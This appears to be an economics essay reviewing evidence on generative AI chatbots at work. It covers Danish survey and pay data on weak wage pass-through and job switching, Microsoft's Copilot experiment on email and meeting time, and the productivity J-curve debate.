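Even if the rate of pass-through is uncertain, the reasons it is weak matter for what happens when chatbots save more time. In the textbook model of a competitive labor market, employers have to pay workers what they would be worth to a rival. A worker who teaches herself to use ChatGPT can take that skill to another job, so her pay should rise by the full productivity gain. Gains that depend on her employer's investments should not raise her pay, because she would lose them by leaving.

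The survey found the opposite pattern, with higher pass-through to pay where employers encouraged chatbots. This fits better with models in which employers have some power over wages. Workers also care about their colleagues, commute and hours, so they don't leave for every slightly better offer, and the employer can keep part of any gain. A firm that becomes more productive raises pay mainly when it wants to expand and needs to attract workers. The effect would then appear in employment and pay across the firm rather than in a gap between adopters and their colleagues. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots showed no such growth, although a small increase could have gone undetected.

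The March 2026 version also includes a competitive model in which workers at encouraged workplaces bear part of the cost of encouragement. In simplified notation,

change in an adopter's pay = productivity gain from the chatbot − κ/(ε − 1)

Here κ is the cost of encouraging chatbot use, as a share of profits, and ε is the percentage by which a firm's sales fall when it raises its price by 1 percent. If κ is 4 percent and ε is 5, the deduction is 1 percent, which would cancel a 1 percent productivity gain. The same deduction would lower the pay of colleagues who never use a chatbot. But workers who didn't adopt chatbots fared about as well at workplaces that encouraged their use as at other workplaces, so there is little support in the data for this explanation.

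#### Use without the employer's approval

Many workers started using chatbots on their own initiative. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that these workers are in a weak position to ask for a raise, because their managers may not know about the productivity gain or may not approve of how they achieved it. Time saved on existing tasks may also be worth little to an employer who has not reorganized the work to use it.

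The difference between 3 and 7 percent supports this explanation, but it comes from the same survey answers. In the pay records, even encouraged adopters show no sign of higher pay, which the March 2026 version calls surprising. Lack of approval can therefore be only part of the explanation, unless raises at encouraged workplaces were too small to detect.

#### Chatbots as a perk

Workers may also accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their jobs easier or more interesting. The lower turnover among new customer support agents is consistent with this. The Danish evidence is weaker, since only 20 percent of adopters in the March 2026 version said that chatbots had increased their job satisfaction, and only 14 percent of those in customer support did.

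If access to chatbots were a valuable perk, fewer people should also leave workplaces that encourage their use. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in departures, but their estimates rule out only changes larger than 0.5 percent of employment per month. A change of that size could add up to about 6 percent over a year, so they could have missed a useful improvement in retention.

#### Rigid wages

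Some pay systems leave little room to reward an individual's productivity. About 96 percent of teachers covered by collective agreements have their wages set centrally. For software developers with such agreements, almost all pay negotiations take place within the firm. Customer support lies in between, and the largest group of its workers have agreements that set minimum pay and leave the rest to local negotiation.

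If rigid wages were the main obstacle, developers' pay should have risen more than teachers' pay, especially since developers reported much larger time savings. The March 2026 version finds no systematic difference between the two. Individual earnings also vary widely from year to year, so most Danish pay is not frozen. This evidence counts against rigidity as the main explanation, but not decisively, because the estimates for single occupations are imprecise and the data cover only two years of pay negotiations.

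### Adopters changed occupations more often

Although average pay stayed flat, Humlum and Vestergaard find in the March 2026 version that adopters moved into new occupations more often than non-adopters after ChatGPT's launch. They tracked each worker's hours in the occupation the worker held in December 2024. Relative to November 2022, these hours had risen by about 4 percent of a full-time job more for adopters than for non-adopters. The averaged estimate is lower, at 1.3 percent, but it is 4.1 percent for daily users.

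Humlum and Vestergaard link this to the larger gains that experiments found for novices. If an AI assistant can help a beginner perform like someone with several more months of experience, it may also help people enter occupations they would otherwise have found too difficult. The effect was strongest in IT support and, to some extent, among office clerks. It was absent among teachers and accountants, whose jobs require years of formal education.

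Customer support fits this account less well. Novice support workers became much more productive with the AI assistant, yet the Danish study found little extra movement into the occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that support workers often depend on their employer's IT systems, so newcomers cannot easily make up for missing skills with a chatbot of their own.

The earnings of adopters who changed occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers employed at both dates. Three of those points came from moving into occupations with higher average wages. If 4 percent of adopters made the extra moves and each gained 12 percent, the average adopter's earnings would rise by only about 0.5 percent, too little to show up in the main pay estimates.

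The 12 points are not an estimate of chatbots' effect on these workers. The comparison group is all other workers, most of whom probably stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation to earn more. Comparing adopters who switched occupations with non-adopters who switched would have been more informative.

It is also unclear whether chatbots led to the moves. Moving may instead have led people to adopt chatbots, since those new to an occupation have more to learn. Adopters and non-adopters had followed similar paths before ChatGPT's launch, which makes it less likely that adopters were always more prone to switching, but does not show whether adoption caused the moves or the moves caused adoption. Switching was no more common at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, even though encouragement greatly increased their use. This is some evidence against chatbots causing the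 moves, although encouraging existing staff to use them would not necessarily help outsiders get in. The survey did not record exactly when each worker adopted a chatbot, so Humlum and Vestergaard cannot establish whether the adoption or the move came first.

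## The Microsoft Copilot experiment: where saved time goes and how slowly organizations change

The customer support study covered agents who work largely alone and whose output is easy to count. Most office jobs instead mix email, meetings and shared documents. Microsoft and 66 large firms tested an AI assistant in such jobs between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 7,137 workers.

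The assistant was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Microsoft's programs for email (Outlook), video meetings (Teams) and documents (Word). It can summarize a chain of emails, draft a reply or answer questions about a meeting in progress. Each firm recruited volunteers, and a randomly chosen group of them received Copilot for six months. The firms did not require anyone to use it for particular tasks.

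Random assignment removes the main doubt about the Danish comparison, in which workers chose whether to use a chatbot. Unlike the writing and consulting experiments, the Copilot experiment studied people doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft's software also logged how they spent their time, so the results don't depend on their memory.

The logs do not record what workers wrote, how good it was or what they earned. The control group could use ChatGPT, so the experiment measures what Copilot added to the tools people already had. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the paper's four authors.

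### Less email, but no fewer meetings

The table gives the main results from the May 2025 version of the paper. "Regular users" are workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks after they received it.

| Outcome | Average before | Effect of access | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours per week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours, hours per week | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
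| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email, hours per week | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Email conversations replied to per week | 13.6 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video meetings, hours per week | 5.2 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Time in Word, hours per week | 1.6 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Documents completed per week | 0.8 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Time from start to completion, documents with several authors | 12 days | −1.7 days | −3.0 days |
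| Time from start to completion, documents with one author | 6.6 days | Not significant | Not significant |

Regular users answered as many emails as before in an estimated 31 percent less time, a saving of 3.6 hours, but this estimate is probably too high. Access to Copilot raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, and dividing the average saving of 1.29 hours by 0.36 gives 3.6. This assumes that only regular users saved time. If occasional users also saved some, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

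The latest version, from November 2025, estimates that access to Copilot cut time spent on email by 1.4 hours a week, or 12 percent, and that using it cut that time by 2 hours, or 17 percent. It again finds no significant change in meetings or writing. Since the effect of access hardly changed between versions, the estimate for users probably fell because more people were counted as users.

In a 40-hour week, 1.4 hours is 3.5 percent and 2 hours is 5 percent, not far from the 2.8 percent that users reported in the May 2025 version of the Danish study. The comparison is loose because the Copilot figures cover only email. The logs also count short gaps between emails as email time, so a worker who dealt with her messages in one sitting would appear to spend less time on them even if she read and wrote no faster. Still, the experiment, which offered Copilot to randomly chosen workers and measured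 their time with software logs, points to an effect of roughly the size that Danish workers estimated for themselves.

### Is coordination the obstacle?

Dillon and colleagues argue that Copilot changed the parts of the job that workers could change on their own. A worker can reorganize her own inbox, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. Few colleagues could adopt new habits together, because each firm could buy at most 300 licenses and the typical participant had only one close coworker with Copilot.

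Meetings might also have stayed the same length because they became more useful. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the experiment, suggests that workers may respond to automatic summaries by moving more work into meetings, such as brainstorming, instead of cutting back on meetings. If so, the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed too. Dillon and colleagues found few such changes, and time in recurring meetings stayed the same. Participants with Copilot became slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do on their own.

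The results for documents fit the argument less well. A worker who writes a document alone needs nobody's agreement to write it faster, yet these documents took as long as before. Regular users did finish documents with several authors about 25 percent sooner. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot helps people keep up with their coauthors' edits, and that these documents, which take 12 days, leave more room for savings. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply that whether people work alone or together doesn't by itself predict where Copilot helps. The estimates are also imprecise, because more than half of the participants seldom used Word.

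A more direct test is whether Copilot changed people's work more when more of their colleagues had it. Dillon and colleagues split the participants at the median share of close coworkers with access and found no significant differences between the two halves. But even in the upper half, only 37 percent of close coworkers had Copilot on average, so the experiment could not show what happens when a whole team gets it. The coordination argument is still a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment did not test it well.

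### What workers do with the time

Regular Copilot users gained about four hours a week of longer stretches without email, but the logs don't record what they did with that time. In the Danish survey, users reported how they spent the time chatbots saved them. The share who said they spent it on other tasks in their job was 80 percent in the May 2025 version of the paper and 85 percent in the March 2026 version. In the later version, about 30 percent said they spent more time on the same tasks they had sped up, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure.

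These percentages are shares of respondents rather than of hours saved, and each person could choose more than one answer. Someone who spent most of the saved time on other tasks and a little on coffee would be counted under both. Workers may also be reluctant to report longer breaks, even in a confidential survey.

Records of software developers' work show a similar pattern. MIT IDE's *Beyond Productivity: GenAI and the Changing Nature of Work* describes research on developers who received free early access to GitHub Copilot, a separate Microsoft product that suggests code. As a share of their tasks, core work such as coding rose by 12 percent, while managerial work, such as reviewing other people's requests for changes, fell by 25 percent.

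Pay records show little of how workers move time from one task to another. Suppose an accountant on a 37-hour contract finishes her reports an hour sooner each week and uses the hour to advise a client. Her employer still records 37 hours and pays the same salary. Any extra income from the client appears in the firm's accounts and reaches her only if she later gets a raise. If she spends the hour tidying old files instead, her recorded hours and pay are the same, although the firm gains almost nothing.

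The flat Danish figures are therefore consistent with saved time being valuable or nearly worthless. Workers usually do their most important tasks first, so an extra hour is probably worth less than an average one, but the survey did not measure the value of the additional work. Some benefits to workers are unlikely to show up in official hours. Regular Copilot users spent 0.8 fewer hours each week on email outside their normal working day, and those hours are not recorded for most salaried employees.

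Some of the saved time may also go into work that the tool creates. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, staff in a British government trial reported saving 1.3 hours per drafting task, but scheduling tasks took about 35 minutes longer with Copilot. The article reports no evidence of higher overall productivity.

### New tasks, including policing AI

In the March 2026 version, also, 8 percent of Danish chatbot users at workplaces without any chatbot measures had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI. The share was about 17 percent where employers actively supported chatbots.

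Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers to describe these tasks and sorted the answers into three groups. About 42 percent of the AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as prompting a chatbot repeatedly until it produces usable product descriptions. Another 35 percent involved checking AI output or enforcing rules on its use. About 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace, as when software developers adapted coding assistants to their own projects or legal staff drafted policies on what colleagues may use chatbots for.

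Some of this work falls on people who have never used a chatbot for work. Across all 11 occupations, 4 percent of these non-users reported new workloads because of AI. Among teachers who were non-users, 10 percent did, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. Detecting homework written by AI was one of the most common new tasks for teachers.

Humlum and Vestergaard see these tasks as support for theories in which a new technology creates demand for labor as well as replacing it. The tasks do add hours of work, but they differ greatly in how much they add to output. A developer who adapts a coding assistant may save the whole team time next year. A teacher who checks essays for AI is trying to keep homework as valuable as it was before. Chatbots create that extra hour of work for her, but asking users how much time chatbots save them would not measure it.

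### Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

Fitting AI into the workplace is a complementary investment, meaning the training, new workflows and other changes an organization must make before it benefits from a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021 how such investment can distort productivity figures. A firm pays people to redesign its work, but the redesign is not a product it can sell, so the cost shows up immediately and the benefit later. Measured productivity first stalls or dips and then rises, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

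Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It introduces chatbots and assigns five employees to retrain colleagues and rewrite procedures. The other 95 each produce 3 percent more, for a total of about 98 units. Output per employee has fallen by 2 percent, even though each person still in production makes more. Two years later the five return to production, and the new procedures allow each employee to produce 1.1 units a year, so the firm produces 110.

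Such a delay can last decades. In a 1990 paper on electric motors, the economic historian Paul David showed that American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Owners had at first replaced steam engines with electric motors and kept the rest of the factory as it was. The large gains came after they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the buildings around the flow of work.

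#### Evidence that employers' measures matter

In the May 2025 version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard compared otherwise similar workers and found that 83 percent had adopted chatbots when their employers encouraged it, compared with 47 percent without encouragement. Daily use was 21 percent with encouragement and 8 percent without. The gap in adoption between men and women was also smaller with encouragement, at 5 percentage points instead of 11.9. Encouraged users reported benefits, including time savings, quality and creativity, that were 10 to 40 percent greater.

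The March 2026 version reports results separately for each employer measure. Where employers took no measures, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work. The share was 57 percent where the employer only provided a company chatbot, 69 percent where it only provided training, and 76 percent where it only encouraged use. Training and company chatbots without encouragement were associated with smaller reported gains than encouragement was. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that such programs often aim to prevent misuse, because workers with employer-provided training more often had new tasks in ethics and compliance.

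Some employers may have encouraged chatbot use because their staff had more use for the tools, but the results held up when the researchers accounted for firms' age, size and productivity and each worker's mix of tasks. Encouragement also leads some people to use chatbots who expected too little benefit to start on their own, which should lower the average benefit among users. The survey comparison may therefore understate the effect on a given worker.

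The Copilot experiment offers some support, because everyone in the treatment group received the same tool. Workers at the least active firm used it in 6 percent of weeks on average, compared with 75 percent at the most active. A worker's firm alone explained about 26 percent of the variation in use, while the worker's own email, meeting and document habits before the experiment explained 12 percent. Training and management could account for the difference between firms, but Dillon and colleagues had no data on either.

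#### Workplaces that did everything

Humlum and Vestergaard detected no effect on earnings or employment even at workplaces where the employer encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot and offered training. In the March 2026 version of their paper, 93 percent of workers at these workplaces had used a chatbot, about 28 percent used one daily, and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. This suggests that missing investment doesn't fully explain the flat Danish figures.

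This is the study's best evidence against blaming a lack of investment, but it is not conclusive, partly because the group is small. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbots, and 29 percent of those also offered both a company chatbot and training, so the group includes roughly one in eight employers. The researchers could have missed a modest rise in pay in that group.

Defenders of the J-curve can also reply that these measures are easy and recent. A firm can announce in a single email that it welcomes chatbots, and many of the company chatbots were lightly adapted versions of ChatGPT. Such steps resemble replacing a steam engine with an electric motor without redesigning the factory. It takes years to decide which jobs should exist, who approves what and how work passes between departments, and the survey did not measure how much of this employers had done. The pay data also end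 only two years after ChatGPT's launch.

The reply is reasonable, but its defenders could use it to excuse any disappointing result for decades unless they say what would prove them wrong. A fair test would compare output per hour over time at the workplaces that invested most and at similar workplaces that invested little. If those that redesigned jobs around AI had not pulled ahead by the end of the decade, the J-curve would be a poor explanation in the case of chatbots. Equal gains at workplaces that had changed nothing would also count against it, because they would suggest that better AI models were the cause. A general rise in productivity would not settle the question, because the models are improving while firms reorganize.

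### What firms report

Humlum and Vestergaard cannot run this test because their Danish data on firms' finances stop in 2022. Surveys of firms in other countries partly fill the gap. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and co-authors, covers the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to Humlum and Vestergaard's summary, it found that generative AI was widespread but that firms perceived little effect on employment or on productivity measured by revenue.

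That makes it less likely that output in Denmark rose a lot while pay stayed flat, although managers may judge AI's effect on their firms no better than workers judge the time it saves them. It does not show whether firms are in the trough of a J-curve or have simply gained little, because the two look the same at this stage.

Kristina McElheran and co-authors (2025) found a J-curve among American manufacturers, where performance worsened after firms adopted AI and improved later. But their data end in 2021 and concern AI in industrial production, which can require new equipment and changes on the factory floor. A chatbot subscription disrupts a firm much less, so if the same pattern holds for chatbots, the initial dip may be too small to detect and the later gains may be smaller too.

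### How the Danish authors changed their explanation

In May 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard attributed the flat earnings to "modest productivity gains" and weak pass-through to wages. They already saw a role for complementary investment, writing that the gains were small partly because many workers lacked the favorable conditions of the experiments.

By March 2026, Humlum and Vestergaard were stressing that a substantial share of users reported large time savings and better work. They now argued that employers were adapting to AI by reorganizing tasks, before any change in earnings or total hours. In their summary of this version of the paper, they compare the situation with the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

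The emphasis shifted from the average user's small time saving to the minority with large savings and to the new tasks. New survey evidence did not prompt this shift, since both versions rely mainly on the survey from late 2024, and the additional pay data were also flat.

Only data on output could distinguish the two explanations. If gains were modest, chatbots had added little to firms' output by 2024, but firms may already have been producing more or better work with the same staff and payroll if gains were substantial and reorganized work absorbed them.

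The evidence for absorption is also weaker than the later wording implies. More than 80 percent of users had no new AI tasks, even at supportive workplaces, so such tasks cannot explain most workers' flat pay. Users far more often moved saved time to existing tasks, but the average amount of time was small. Humlum and Vestergaard show that tasks changed while pay stayed flat, but they do not show that pay would have risen if the tasks had stayed the same.
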